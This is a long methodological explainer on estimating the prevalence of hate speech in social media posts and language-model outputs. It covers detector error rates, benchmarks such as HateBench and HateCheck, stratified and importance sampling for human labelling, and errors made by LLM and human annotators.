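These results are good evidence against relying on the default threshold, but much weaker evidence that any of the rules can measure rare hate. None of the datasets was about hate speech, and the test sets contained at least 10% positive items at nine of the twelve prevalences that Schumacher and colleagues tried. An average error of 4.4 points is acceptable when the true share is 40%, but it makes the estimate useless when the true share is 1%. Errors were smaller on some large datasets with well-separated classes. On one of these, with about 130,000 particle-physics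 records, the median sweep was off by about half a point, which is still half of the prevalence in the running example.

A threshold also discards information, because an output that barely reaches it counts the same as one with the highest possible score. Other methods use all the scores. Forman's mixture model takes the score distributions of known positive and negative items and finds the mix of the two that best fits the scores in the new set. In Forman's tests, it came close to the true share of 20% with only ten positive training examples, while plain and corrected counts were far too low. In the larger comparison, the best methods of this kind were about as accurate as the median sweep. Like the threshold rules, they assume that hateful and harmless texts each score as they did in the labelled data.

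## How accurate hate detectors are on real posts and on model outputs

The detector in the running example, with a recall of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.2%, is better than the public detectors that researchers have tested on ordinary tweets. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which people label either random samples of real posts, where hate is rare, or outputs that researchers provoked from language models, where hate is common.

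### Real posts

The largest test on real posts is the Twitter audit by Tonneau and colleagues. They drew a random sample of 30,000 original tweets in each of eight languages from all 375 million public tweets posted over 24 hours in September 2022. They added samples from four English-speaking countries and samples weighted towards tweets with many likes and replies, for a total of 540,000 tweets. Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy, and the lead author checked every tweet that at least one of them had called hateful. In the eight random language samples, 706 of the 240,000 tweets (0.29%) were hateful.

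For each language, the team ran up to five popular open-source detectors as well as Perspective, and kept the one with the highest average precision. That was Perspective in all eight languages. Even so, no threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any of them. Random scores would earn an average precision about equal to the prevalence, so the last column of this table divides the first by the second:

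| Language | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Prevalence | Average precision | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.60% | 0.31 | 50 |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.50% | 0.02 | 4 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.32% | 0.28 | 90 |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.25% | 0.08 | 30 |
| German | 74 | 0.25% | 0.12 | 50 |
| English | 58 | 0.19% | 0.11 | 60 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.12% | 0.08 | 60 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.11% | 0.21 | 200 |

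The detectors clearly pick up something in every language, but in most of them a low prevalence drags precision down. Turkish is the exception, with hardly any signal at all. Perspective doesn't officially support Turkish, which probably explains it. Poor labels probably don't, since the Turkish annotators agreed with each other more than those in any other language. English did worse than French, Spanish and Portuguese, although it has far more training data. (The Portuguese figure rests on 32 hateful tweets, so it could easily be off by a lot.)

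Across languages, about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. This ranking is useful for moderation, because reviewers could find half the hate by reading about one tweet in thirty. But counting every tweet in the top 3.2% as hateful would give eleven times the true prevalence, with about 21 false alarms for every hit. Recall would be 0.50 and the false positive rate about 3.1%, fifteen times the running detector's. The break-even prevalence would be nearly 6%, about twenty times the share of tweets that were actually hateful.

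Of the tweets with the top 0.5% of scores, 38% were offensive but attacked no protected group. Other false alarms quoted or mentioned hate without endorsing it, or depended on context that the tweet didn't contain. Searching for very explicit wording doesn't avoid false alarms either. Tonneau and colleagues searched the whole day's tweets for nine phrases that call outright for killing or exterminating a group. They read the 90 matches and found that only five were hateful.

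Even GPT-5.1, a large language model, reached high recall only at very low precision. The prompt told it not to count general profanity or merely offensive posts as hate, but to count "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group. The human labels followed a policy against direct attacks and incitement, so some of GPT-5.1's false alarms may come from the difference in definitions. The team tried only one prompt, so the result is weak evidence about what the model could do with a better one.

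### How much worse than on benchmarks?

An earlier study of the same day's tweets compared real posts with the tests that researchers usually rely on. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HATEDAY*, tested detectors on three kinds of text. Averaged over languages, countries and models, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of short sentences written to test specific abilities, 40% on academic hate-speech datasets, and 9.4% on random tweets. There was no language or country in which the best detector had precision and recall both above 50%. Perspective's results in two languages show how far benchmark scores can mislead:

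| Language | HateCheck | Academic datasets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.1% | 58.9% | 10.1% |
| French | 96.9% | 40.1% | 37.7% |

On HateCheck the two languages look the same, and on the academic datasets English looks better. On random tweets, French is well ahead.

The fall from 87% to 9% overstates how much worse the detectors are at telling hateful from harmless text in real tweets. Most HateCheck sentences are hateful, so even random scores would have an average precision well above 50% there, but less than 1% on random tweets. Part of the drop therefore comes from hate being rarer in the tweets, which lowers precision. The rest is harder to estimate. The study's explanations include the amount of offensive language in real posts and a mismatch between the groups that people attack on Twitter and those in academic datasets.

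Prevalence was also higher in this study, averaging 0.7%, because its definition of hate included attacks on political groups. Tonneau and colleagues found a prevalence of 1.0% in the German sample, where 66% of the hate was political. The later audit, which used Twitter's policy to define hate, found 0.25%.

### Model outputs

HateBench, by Shen and colleagues, is the main public test of hate detectors on text written by language models. They gave six older models from 2022 to 2024 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT) six short prompts, half of them negative, about each of 34 identity groups. After removing refusals, they tested eight detectors on the remaining 7,838 outputs, 3,641 of which were hateful. Becker and colleagues later ran two newer systems on the same outputs: OpenAI's current moderation model, omni-Moderation, and GPT-5-mini, a general language model that they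 prompted to label hate.

Shen and colleagues report no false positive rates, but the calculation used earlier for Perspective works for every detector. TweetHate, which has the best overall score, has a recall of 0.808, so it correctly flagged 2,942 hateful outputs. Its precision of 0.892 means that these were 89.2% of its flags, so it flagged about 3,298 outputs in total, 356 of them wrongly. There were 4,197 harmless outputs, so its false positive rate was about 8.5%.

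Now apply those error rates to 100,000 outputs of which 1,000 are hateful. TweetHate would make 808 hits and about 8,400 false alarms, and flag 9.2% of the outputs. The same calculation for all ten systems gives:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Flagged share if 1% were hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.892 | 0.808 | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| omni-Moderation | 0.823 | 0.854 | 15.9% | 16.6% |
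| GPT-5-mini | 0.817 | 0.918 | 17.8% | 18.6% |
| OpenAI's older Moderation | 0.807 | 0.896 | 18.6% | 19.3% |
| LFTW | 0.793 | 0.845 | 19.1% | 19.8% |
| Perspective | 0.774 | 0.867 | 22.0% | 22.6% |
| Detoxify (Original) | 0.724 | 0.858 | 28.4% | 28.9% |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 0.691 | 0.760 | 29.5% | 29.9% |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.704 | 0.814 | 29.7% | 30.2% |
| HSBERT | 0.715 | 0.895 | 30.9% | 31.5% |

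The best detector in the benchmark would overstate the amount of hate about ninefold, and the worst about thirtyfold. A reader given only TweetHate's precision of 89% would not expect errors this large.

TweetHate's 9.2% false positive rate may not hold in practice, because the harmless outputs in HateBench were all about identity groups and about half came from jailbroken models. A recipe or a piece of code is much less likely to set off a detector. The grader that OpenAI ran on ordinary ChatGPT traffic had a false positive rate of at most about 0.011% for GPT-5, some 800 times lower than TweetHate's. That grader is a different system with unknown recall, but the difference in texts could plausibly explain most of the gap. A false positive rate measured on one set of outputs can be wrong by orders of magnitude for another.

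A rough comparison suggests that the rarity of hate on Twitter accounts for most of the difference between the detectors' good results in HateBench and their bad results in the Twitter audit. Suppose again that the scores of hateful and harmless texts follow two bell curves of equal width. Perspective's recall and false positive rate in HateBench then imply that the curves are 1.9 standard deviations apart. The audit's figures, with half of the hate in the top 3.2% of scores, imply the same distance. For the running detector, the distance was 3.13. The comparison is rough because it averages over eight languages and real scores aren't bell-shaped.

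### Differences between generating models

Overall figures hide large differences between the models that wrote the text. Shen and colleagues report macro-averaged F1 for each one, and for a collection of human-written posts:

| Who wrote the text | Perspective | OpenAI's older Moderation | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.878 | 0.905 | 0.840 |
| GPT-4 | 0.621 | 0.658 | 0.824 |
| Vicuna | 0.885 | 0.909 | 0.949 |
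| Baichuan2 | 0.855 | 0.899 | 0.917 |
| Dolly2 | 0.809 | 0.852 | 0.787 |
| OPT | 0.715 | 0.726 | 0.731 |
| People | 0.679 | 0.632 | 0.742 |

Perspective's F1 fell from 0.878 on GPT-3.5 to 0.621 on GPT-4 entirely because of false alarms on GPT-4's profane but harmless text. Its F1 and its accuracy on harmless outputs together imply a recall of about 0.94 on GPT-3.5 and 0.98 on GPT-4. A fall in F1 could therefore mean that a prevalence estimate is too low or, as here, much too high.

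Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors become less effective on newer models, but there is little evidence of a general trend. The evidence comes mainly from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and TweetHate did almost equally well on both. OPT, the oldest of the six models, was also hard for all three detectors. Unreliable labels may explain some of that difficulty, because the human labellers agreed less about OPT's outputs than about any other model's. They agreed very well about GPT-4's outputs, so the false alarms there are the detectors' mistakes.

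Tests on newer models have run into a different problem, which is that recall can't be measured when a model produces no hateful outputs. Becker and colleagues got none from some OpenAI models, according to GPT-5-mini's labels. They did get 1,253 hateful outputs out of 1,836 from Mistral-Instruct, a small open model, but it is still unknown whether detectors would catch the rare hate that a current OpenAI model produces.

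The rerun took its reference labels from GPT-5-mini, which is itself an imperfect detector. On the original HateBench outputs, it labelled 748 harmless texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as harmless, so it counted too much hate. Its errors were worst on OPT. In the new data it labelled 742 of OPT's outputs as hateful, whereas people had found 310 in the original data from the same version of the model. Becker and colleagues checked 100 of the new OPT outputs by hand and disagreed with GPT-5-mini on 36, mostly because it had called harmless text hateful. At least part of the apparent doubling is therefore probably due to GPT-5-mini's errors.

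Using GPT-5-mini as the reference can also favour detectors that make the same mistakes. In the new data, omni-Moderation scored best on every measure, which Becker and colleagues think is probably because OpenAI made both it and GPT-5-mini. TweetHate had been slightly ahead on the original outputs, which were labelled by humans.

### Misses and false alarms by target group

A detector can also have different error rates for hate against different groups. In HateBench, Perspective's F1 on model outputs ranged from 0.667 for texts about gay people to 0.933 for texts about Christians. The texts about different groups also differed in wording, so these scores don't show whether the target or the wording caused the gap.

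Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, varied only the group named in each sentence. They took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, 325 of them hateful, and filled each with seven groups in turn: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Four language models from Chinese companies then labelled the sentences. All four were excellent by the usual standard, with balanced accuracy (the average of recall and one minus the false positive rate) between 0.953 and 0.966 on the full HateCheck set.

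Yet Hy4 Preview's verdict on 10.5% of the hateful templates depended on which group the sentence named. For the other three models, the figures were 6.2%, 2.2% and 0.9%. Detection was worst for hateful sentences about women. Hy4 missed these 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. For example, Hy4 treated "I really can't stand women like you" as dislike of an individual, but labelled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

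Telling the models that sex is a protected characteristic didn't clearly help. With HateCheck's definition in the prompt, the gap for women fell to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition doesn't list immigrants, and Hy4's excess misses for them rose from 2.9 points to 6.7 with the definition in the prompt. The omission came up in Hy4's explanations.

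This difference between groups has little effect on the total count. Hy4 missed about 9% of the hateful templates about women and about 1% of those about other groups. If it labelled 1,000 hateful outputs about women and 1,000 about other groups, it would find roughly 910 and 990. The error in the total is small compared with the error from a false positive rate of even 1% when hate is rare. The difference matters more when comparing how often a model's outputs attack women with how often they attack Muslims, or when tracking a model whose hate shifts from one target to another. Multicalibration, which adjusts scores to be accurate within groups as well as overall, may reduce such gaps.

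Balanced accuracy alone gives little information about how close the share a detector flags is to the share that is hateful. A value of 0.966 means that the miss rate and the false positive rate add up to 6.8%. In a set that is 1% hateful, a detector with that score would flag 0.93% of the set if its only errors were misses, and 7.7% if its only errors were false positives.

False alarms in this study depended less on the target group. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% for any other group. But 8 of its 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. When the groups were compared on identical sentences, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points. MiniMax M3.1 Flash had trouble with counter-speech regardless of the target, wrongly flagging 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate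 to oppose it. That error could matter a good deal for chatbots, which often repeat a hateful claim before rejecting it.

Agreement between detectors is also not a safe sign that they are right. All four were wrong on the same 26 HateCheck sentences, compared with about three if their errors had been independent. Most of the 26 were personal abuse, such as "You are human garbage", which HateCheck doesn't count as hate because it targets no group. A majority vote of the four would still have flagged all of this abuse as hate.

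HateCheck sentences are short and artificial, and Wang and Song tested only English. A larger study also used artificial sentences but covered more groups and more familiar systems. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes of the University of Pennsylvania ran 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups through seven systems: OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services, Perspective, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. Each sentence combined "all" or "some" with a group and a phrase, and some added a call for hostility or harm.

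The systems often gave different verdicts on the same sentence, and Mistral's moderation service was the most likely to flag one. The systems agreed more on race, gender and sexual orientation than on class, education and personal interests, which many definitions of hate speech leave out. They also disagreed a lot on statements about Christians. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service treated slurs as harmful even in sentences that praised the targeted group, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment.

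Fasching and Lelkes had not yet compared the systems' classifications with human judgements, so their results show that the systems disagree but not which ones are wrong. The disagreement alone makes it hard to compare the shares of text that different systems flag. Newer models have since replaced all the general language models they tested.

### When a detector changes or disappears

Perspective is still running, but Jigsaw, the Google unit that operates it, stopped accepting new requests for access after February 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service and offers no help with moving to another tool.

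Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Once the service closes, nobody will be able to repeat these papers' measurements or score new outputs in the same way.

The old scores were not all comparable, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without giving users version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues describe how researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of prompts. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to not toxic, and 232 went the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by 49% for the same texts. Rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models in a toxicity benchmark. A developer who had used the two versions a year apart might have wrongly concluded that toxicity had halved.

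Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, or about 85 English words, and its published documentation didn't mention this limit. In HateBench, Dolly2's outputs averaged 107 words, and chatbots often write much longer answers. If models start to write longer replies, more of their text will go unscored, and Perspective's recall can fall even if the detector doesn't change.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) recommends checking for changes in a detector by recording the date of every score and rescoring a fixed control set of texts each time a new model is added. If the control set's results change, the detector has changed, and all the earlier outputs need new scores. The control set can't reveal a change in the detector's error rates that occurs because the model writes differently.

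Outputs can be rescored only if someone kept them. Suppose nobody did, and the current detector has to be replaced by one with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.5%. If prevalence stays at 1%, the flagged share rises from 0.80% to 1.30%, an increase of more than 60% caused entirely by the change of detector.

It is tempting to run both detectors for a month, find the ratio between their flagged shares, and multiply the old figures by it. The ratio depends on prevalence, however:

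| True prevalence | Old detector flags | New detector flags | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.80% | 1.30% | 1.6 |
| 0.2% | 0.32% | 0.66% | 2.1 |

A ratio measured when prevalence was 1% would therefore make the adjusted figures too low for any month when prevalence was 0.2%. A safer way to join the series is to estimate each detector's recall and false positive rate from human labels and correct the two halves separately. Anyone with a series based on Perspective has until the end of December to score a labelled sample of their own outputs. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still compare a new detector with it on those texts, but estimating its error rates on a particular model's outputs would require saved scores for those outputs.

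## Drawing a human-labelled sample when hate is rare

To find out how often a detector errs on a particular model's outputs, people have to label some of those outputs. The labelled outputs and their detector scores form a validation sample, which can be used to estimate prevalence, recall and the false positive rate. When hate is rare, most of the labels go to harmless outputs, which don't help estimate recall. How uncertain the estimates are therefore depends heavily on how people choose the sample.

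### The cost of a random sample

In a simple random sample, every output has the same chance of selection. At a prevalence of 1%, 1,000 labels include about 10 hateful outputs, and recall has to be estimated from those ten. If the sample contains n hateful outputs, the standard error of the estimate (roughly, its typical distance from the truth) is

standard error = √[recall × (1 − recall) ÷ n]

If a detector's true recall is 0.60 and the sample contains ten hateful outputs, the standard error of the recall estimate is 0.15, so an estimate of 0.3 or 0.9 would not be very surprising. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 96 hateful outputs, or about 9,600 labels if 1% of outputs are hateful.

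Estimating prevalence is just as expensive. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculated how many random labels it takes to get within a given percentage of the true share, with 95% probability:

| True share | Within 20% | Within 10% | Within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 865 | 3,458 | 13,830 |
| 1% | 9,508 | 38,031 | 152,122 |
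| 0.1% | 95,941 | 383,762 | 1,535,047 |

Getting the error down to 20% takes roughly 90 hateful outputs however rare hate is, so halving the rate of hate doubles the number of labels needed. At the rate of 39 per 100,000 that Williams and colleagues report for GPT-5.4, finding 96 hateful outputs would take about 246,000 labels. One of Wei and colleagues' annotators labelled about 600 Reddit comments an hour. At that speed, one person would need 16 hours for 9,600 labels and 410 hours for 246,000. Chatbot answers are often longer than Reddit comments, and good labelling needs more than one person per output.

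### Labelling only the flagged outputs

Labelling only the 798 outputs that the detector flagged takes much less work. It gives the precision, 75%, and a good estimate of the false positive rate. The labels identify the 198 false alarms, and because nearly all of the 100,000 outputs are harmless, that total can stand in for the number of harmless outputs.

Labelling only the flagged outputs can't give recall, because all the misses are among the 99,202 unflagged outputs. Recall would be 1 with no misses and 0.13 with 4,000, but the labels on the flagged outputs would be the same in both cases.

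Wei and colleagues built a filter that removed comments containing any of ten keywords from a collection of 1.7 million news comments, 5.9% of which were toxic. Its accuracy was nearly 95% and its precision was 58%, but its recall was only 33%. Someone who checked only the removed comments could not have known that the filter had missed two thirds of the toxic ones.

### Stratified sampling by score

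Stratified sampling directs more of the labelling to outputs that are likely to be hateful. Researchers divide the outputs into groups, or strata, by detector score, then have people label a random sample from each stratum, choosing a larger fraction of the outputs in high-scoring strata. Each labelled output gets a weight of one divided by its chance of selection. The sum of the weights of the outputs labelled hateful estimates the number of hateful outputs in the whole set.

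Suppose the budget is 2,000 labels, with 400 for flagged outputs and 1,600 for unflagged ones. A flagged output has a 400 in 798 chance of selection, so each sampled one represents about two. An unflagged output has a 1,600 in 99,202 chance, so each sampled one represents 62. On average, people would find 301 hateful outputs in the flagged sample and 6.5 in the unflagged sample. Applying the weights gives the true totals of 600 hits and 400 misses. Without the weights, prevalence would appear to be 15% and recall 98%.

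The variance (the square of the standard error) of the estimated number of hateful outputs is a sum over strata:

variance = sum of [(outputs in stratum)² × hateful share × harmless share ÷ labels in stratum]

The flagged stratum contributes about 300 to the variance of the estimated number of hateful outputs, and the unflagged stratum contributes about 24,700, so the standard error is √25,000, or about 158 hateful outputs. For a simple random sample of 2,000, the standard error is 222.

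Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the unflagged stratum. The number of hateful outputs found there varies by about 2.5 from one sample to the next, and each stands for 62 outputs, so the error is about 157. Labelling all 798 flagged outputs would barely reduce it. Shifting labels to the unflagged stratum doesn't help much either. The best split, about 100 flagged and 1,900 unflagged outputs, only lowers the standard error to 148.

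Splitting the unflagged outputs again by score helps a lot more. If the scores follow the bell curves used earlier, 271 of the 400 misses are just below the detector's threshold of 2.88, in a band of 2,325 outputs that score above 2.00. The table shows what 2,000 labels can do with different strata:

| Strata | Labels in each, highest scores first | Standard error, hateful outputs | Standard error, recall |
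|---|---|---|---|
| None (random sample) | 2,000 | 222 | 0.11 |
| Flagged and unflagged | 400; 1,600 | 158 | 0.095 |
| Unflagged split at 2.00 | 150; 320; 1,530 | 103 | 0.061 |
| Unflagged split at 2.00 and 1.57 | 175; 380; 255; 1,190 | 88 | 0.051 |

With four strata, 2,000 labels measure recall about as precisely as 9,600 random ones. (Combining the labels with the scores of the unlabelled outputs can reduce the error further.)

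The last two rows are optimistic for two reasons. They assume the best possible split of labels across strata, which requires knowing how common hate is in each one. Their standard errors also don't show a problem in the lowest stratum, where 59 of about 93,000 outputs are hateful. A sample of 1,190 from that stratum would contain no hateful outputs almost half the time. The variance formula would then give the stratum an error of zero, even though the estimate would leave out all 59.

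Finding no hate in a sample only puts an upper limit on how common hate can be. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 trials without a harmful response, with a 5% risk of being wrong. By the same arithmetic, 1,190 outputs labelled harmless only rule out a rate above 0.25%, so the lowest stratum could contain up to 235 hateful outputs. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual normal-approximation intervals when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. The same problem arises with 2,000 labels if only a handful are hateful.

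Real scores may also separate hate less well than the bell curves do. In the Twitter audit by Tonneau and colleagues, only about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. With 100,000 such tweets, 290 of them hateful, and 2,000 labels, a random sample estimates the number of hateful tweets with a standard error of 120. Splitting the tweets at the top 3.2% and dividing the labels optimally between the two groups lowers the standard error to 99. The split can therefore match the random sample's precision with about a third fewer labels, but even with all 2,000, the 95% interval would run from roughly 100 to 480 hateful tweets.

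The gains are larger when the scores are good. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested a language model that picked out paragraphs about topics such as wages. Most paragraphs about wages scored above 0.9, and very few scored below 0.6. Sampling 60 paragraphs from each of ten score groups, then weighting them, cut the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014.

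### Recall under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation, but doesn't define accuracy. Wei and colleagues argue that platforms should report precision and recall, and designed a stratified estimator to reduce the human labelling needed to estimate recall.

A classifier first scores the content that is still on the platform, and the scores divide it into equally large bins. People label a small pilot sample in each bin, often 50 items. The pilot shows how mixed each bin is, and the remaining labels go to the bins in proportion to

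outputs in the bin × √(hateful share × harmless share)

A bin where nearly everything is harmless gets few labels for its size. To make sure it gets some, Wei and colleagues add one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative label to each pilot sample. The classifier can differ from the system under test, and it must when that system is a keyword filter that gives no scores. A bad classifier wastes labels but doesn't bias the estimate, because people decide what counts as a violation.

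Of the news comments that the keyword filter had left in place, 4.1% were toxic. Estimating that share to within 20% took 2,247 labels with random sampling, but about 940 when the method used eight bins and a fine-tuned language model. With a much simpler classifier based on single words in place of the language model, it took about 1,240.

They then estimated how many personal attacks moderators had removed from six Reddit communities in December 2022:

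| Community | Attacks among visible comments | Comments removed | Recall, at most | Stratified labels needed | Random labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.00% | 0.77% | 10% | 1,033 | 1,401 |
| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 0.70% | 13% | 1,425 | 2,142 |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 0.75% | 15% | 2,078 | 2,455 |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.00% | 0.89% | 18% | 1,488 | 2,567 |
| r/sex | 3.00% | 2.06% | 41% | 2,477 | 3,556 |
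| r/legaladvice | 1.50% | 7.65% | 84% | 5,027 | 7,591 |

The last two columns give the number of labels needed to estimate the share of attacks with an error of at most 20%. Stratifying reduced this number by between 15% and 42%, even though the classifier was trained on a different Reddit community. This is close to the one-third reduction calculated above for tweets.

The recall figures are upper bounds. Wei and colleagues didn't have complete records of removed comments, so they counted every removal as a personal attack. Moderators of r/legaladvice remove many comments for being off topic, so the true recall there could be far below 84%. The removals also include those by human moderators, but the law concerns only automated systems.

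The published margins of error also appear much too small. Each share comes from 400 labels, so the 1.50% for r/legaladvice is six comments, yet its published 95% interval is 1.25% to 1.75%. The study's own estimate of how many labels are needed implies an interval of about 0.6% to 2.4%. For r/politics, it implies about 5% to 9%, instead of the published 6.4% to 7.6%. These two communities still clearly differ, but 400 labels each are too few to rank the four in between.

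### Pinterest's system

One can give each item its own chance of selection instead of forming strata. Pinterest does this daily to measure prevalence, which it defines as the share of views that go to content violating a policy. Facebook has long used a similar measure. Kantor reports in *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* that reviewers labelled a sample of content seen on Facebook from July to September 2020, and that 0.10% to 0.11% of views included hate speech.

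Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest draws its sample. Each item gets a sampling weight:

weight = views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

The score is an existing safety model's estimate of risk. Pinterest sets the exponents ν and γ to 1, so an item with twice the views, or about twice the score, is twice as likely to enter the sample. The small constant ε keeps items with very low scores eligible, so the sample can include violations that the safety model scored at zero. Items with no score get a typical one, such as the day's median.

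An item's draw probability is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, which dates from 1943, then corrects for the unequal chances:

prevalence = sum of (views ÷ draw probability) over violating items in the sample ÷ the same sum over all items in the sample

If every chatbot output counts once, "views" is 1 for all of them. An output with a score of 0.9 is then nine times as likely to enter the sample as one with a score of 0.1, and gets a ninth of the weight in the estimate.

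This method can give unreliable estimates when a few low-scoring items enter the sample with very large weights. Pinterest monitors this risk with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights used in the estimate, divided by the sum of their squares. If 99 items have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 99, the effective sample size of these 100 items is about 4.

Dobi and colleagues simulated different values of γ on 300,000 items, about 0.5% of them violating, with 10,000 labels per sample. Raising γ from 0 (ignoring the score) to 1 increased the violating share of the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the 95% interval 46% narrower. At γ = 2 the interval was about 15% narrower still, but the effective sample size was only 8% of the number of labels. At γ = 4 a fifth of the sample was violating, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1.

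The simulation also tested a safety model whose scores had become less informative. The estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the interval widened by up to 63%. The effective sample size hardly changed despite this, so Pinterest also tracks the number of violating items it finds. In production, using the scores made violating items 6 to 11 times as common in the sample, depending on the policy.

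One can also combine the two approaches by forming strata and then sampling by score within each. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, used this combination to estimate how often a classifier was wrong on six datasets, none about hate. On a small breast cancer dataset, sampling by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, while the combination was 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling. On a dataset of handwritten digits, sampling by score alone was 3.4 times as efficient as random sampling, and the combination was 2.2 times as efficient. The combination is a reasonable safeguard against bad scores, but it isn't always the best choice.

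### Language models as labellers

Pinterest has a language model label the sampled items, which costs about 95% less than human review. This model is also an imperfect detector, and its false positive rate again matters most.

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) compared labellers on adult content that policy experts had labelled. With one prompt, GPT-5's recall was 13.5 percentage points higher than a single non-expert reviewer's, but its false positive rate was 16.5 points higher. With a prompt designed to avoid false positives, its recall was 10.3 points lower than the reviewer's and its false positive rate was 0.5 points lower. The second prompt is much better for measuring something rare, and Pinterest optimises its prompts this way.

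Before Pinterest uses a model to measure prevalence, it compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three human reviewers. Afterwards, people keep checking a random subset of each sample. This subset has to come from the same sampling design, because the model may make more mistakes on risky or popular content than on a convenient test set. Dobi and colleagues recommend correcting the measured prevalence with the Rogan–Gladen estimator if the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of that prevalence. Pinterest keeps its prevalence and error rates confidential, so outsiders can't judge how accurate its published method is in practice.

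### Errors in human labels

Annotators make mistakes too, and a mistake matters most in the stratum with the largest weights. Suppose they wrongly call 0.5% of harmless outputs hateful. They would then mislabel eight of the 1,600 unflagged outputs in the two-stratum sample. Each of these stands for 62 outputs, so the estimated number of misses rises from 400 to about 900. Prevalence then appears to be 1.5% instead of 1%, and recall 0.40 instead of 0.60.

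High agreement between annotators doesn't rule out such errors. Two people labelled 100 Reddit comments for Wei and colleagues and agreed on 96, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). These figures imply that both saw a personal attack in about five comments, and only one did in another four. They agreed on nearly all the harmless comments, but on only about half of those that either considered an attack.

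In their Twitter audit, Tonneau and colleagues had three annotators label each tweet using a written codebook, so that they would apply the same definition, and took the majority label. Agreement was still only moderate, with an overall kappa of 0.50 and a range from 0.36 in Spanish to 0.65 in Turkish.

The team also inserted four known positive examples into every batch of 2,500 tweets, two of them from hate speech datasets. An annotator who missed any of the four had to redo the whole batch. At a prevalence of 0.29%, a batch contains about seven hateful tweets, so without these checks an annotator who never marked anything as hateful could easily go unnoticed. Because hate is rare, the lead author was able to check every tweet with at least one hateful label. This could correct false alarms and recover hate that two of the three annotators missed, but not hate that all three missed.

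People tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When 10% of the images showed such cells, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. Taking the majority vote of seven students led to even more misses, because a majority vote amplifies an error that most people make. When 25% or 50% of the images showed cancerous cells, voting reduced the number of misses.

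In a second experiment, on a medical labelling platform, 20% of the images that needed labels were positive. Workers also received feedback on a separate set of images, and they missed fewer positives when the researchers made half of that set positive instead of 20%. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses. The size of these effects may not carry over to hate speech, because text may differ from images of cells.

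A stratified sample can reduce this problem if the annotators see all the strata mixed together. About 15% of the outputs in the two-stratum sample are hateful. If people label the unflagged outputs separately, only 0.4% of what they see is hateful, and each hateful output they miss lowers the estimate by 62. Hiding the detector's scores also makes sense, since they could influence the labels. The students also made more false alarms when positives were common, so mixing the strata makes it worthwhile to recheck every hateful label in the low-scoring ones.

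### Several outputs from one prompt

If one answer to a prompt is hateful, other answers to the same prompt are more likely to be hateful too. The answers form a cluster, and labelling several of them adds less information than labelling answers to different prompts. The standard formula for how much this increases the variance is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of labelled answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. The effective sample size is the number of labels divided by the design effect. If a test has 300 prompts with five labelled answers each, it has 1,500 labels. When ρ is 0.5, the effective sample size is 500. When all five answers to a prompt are always alike, ρ is 1 and the effective sample size is 300.

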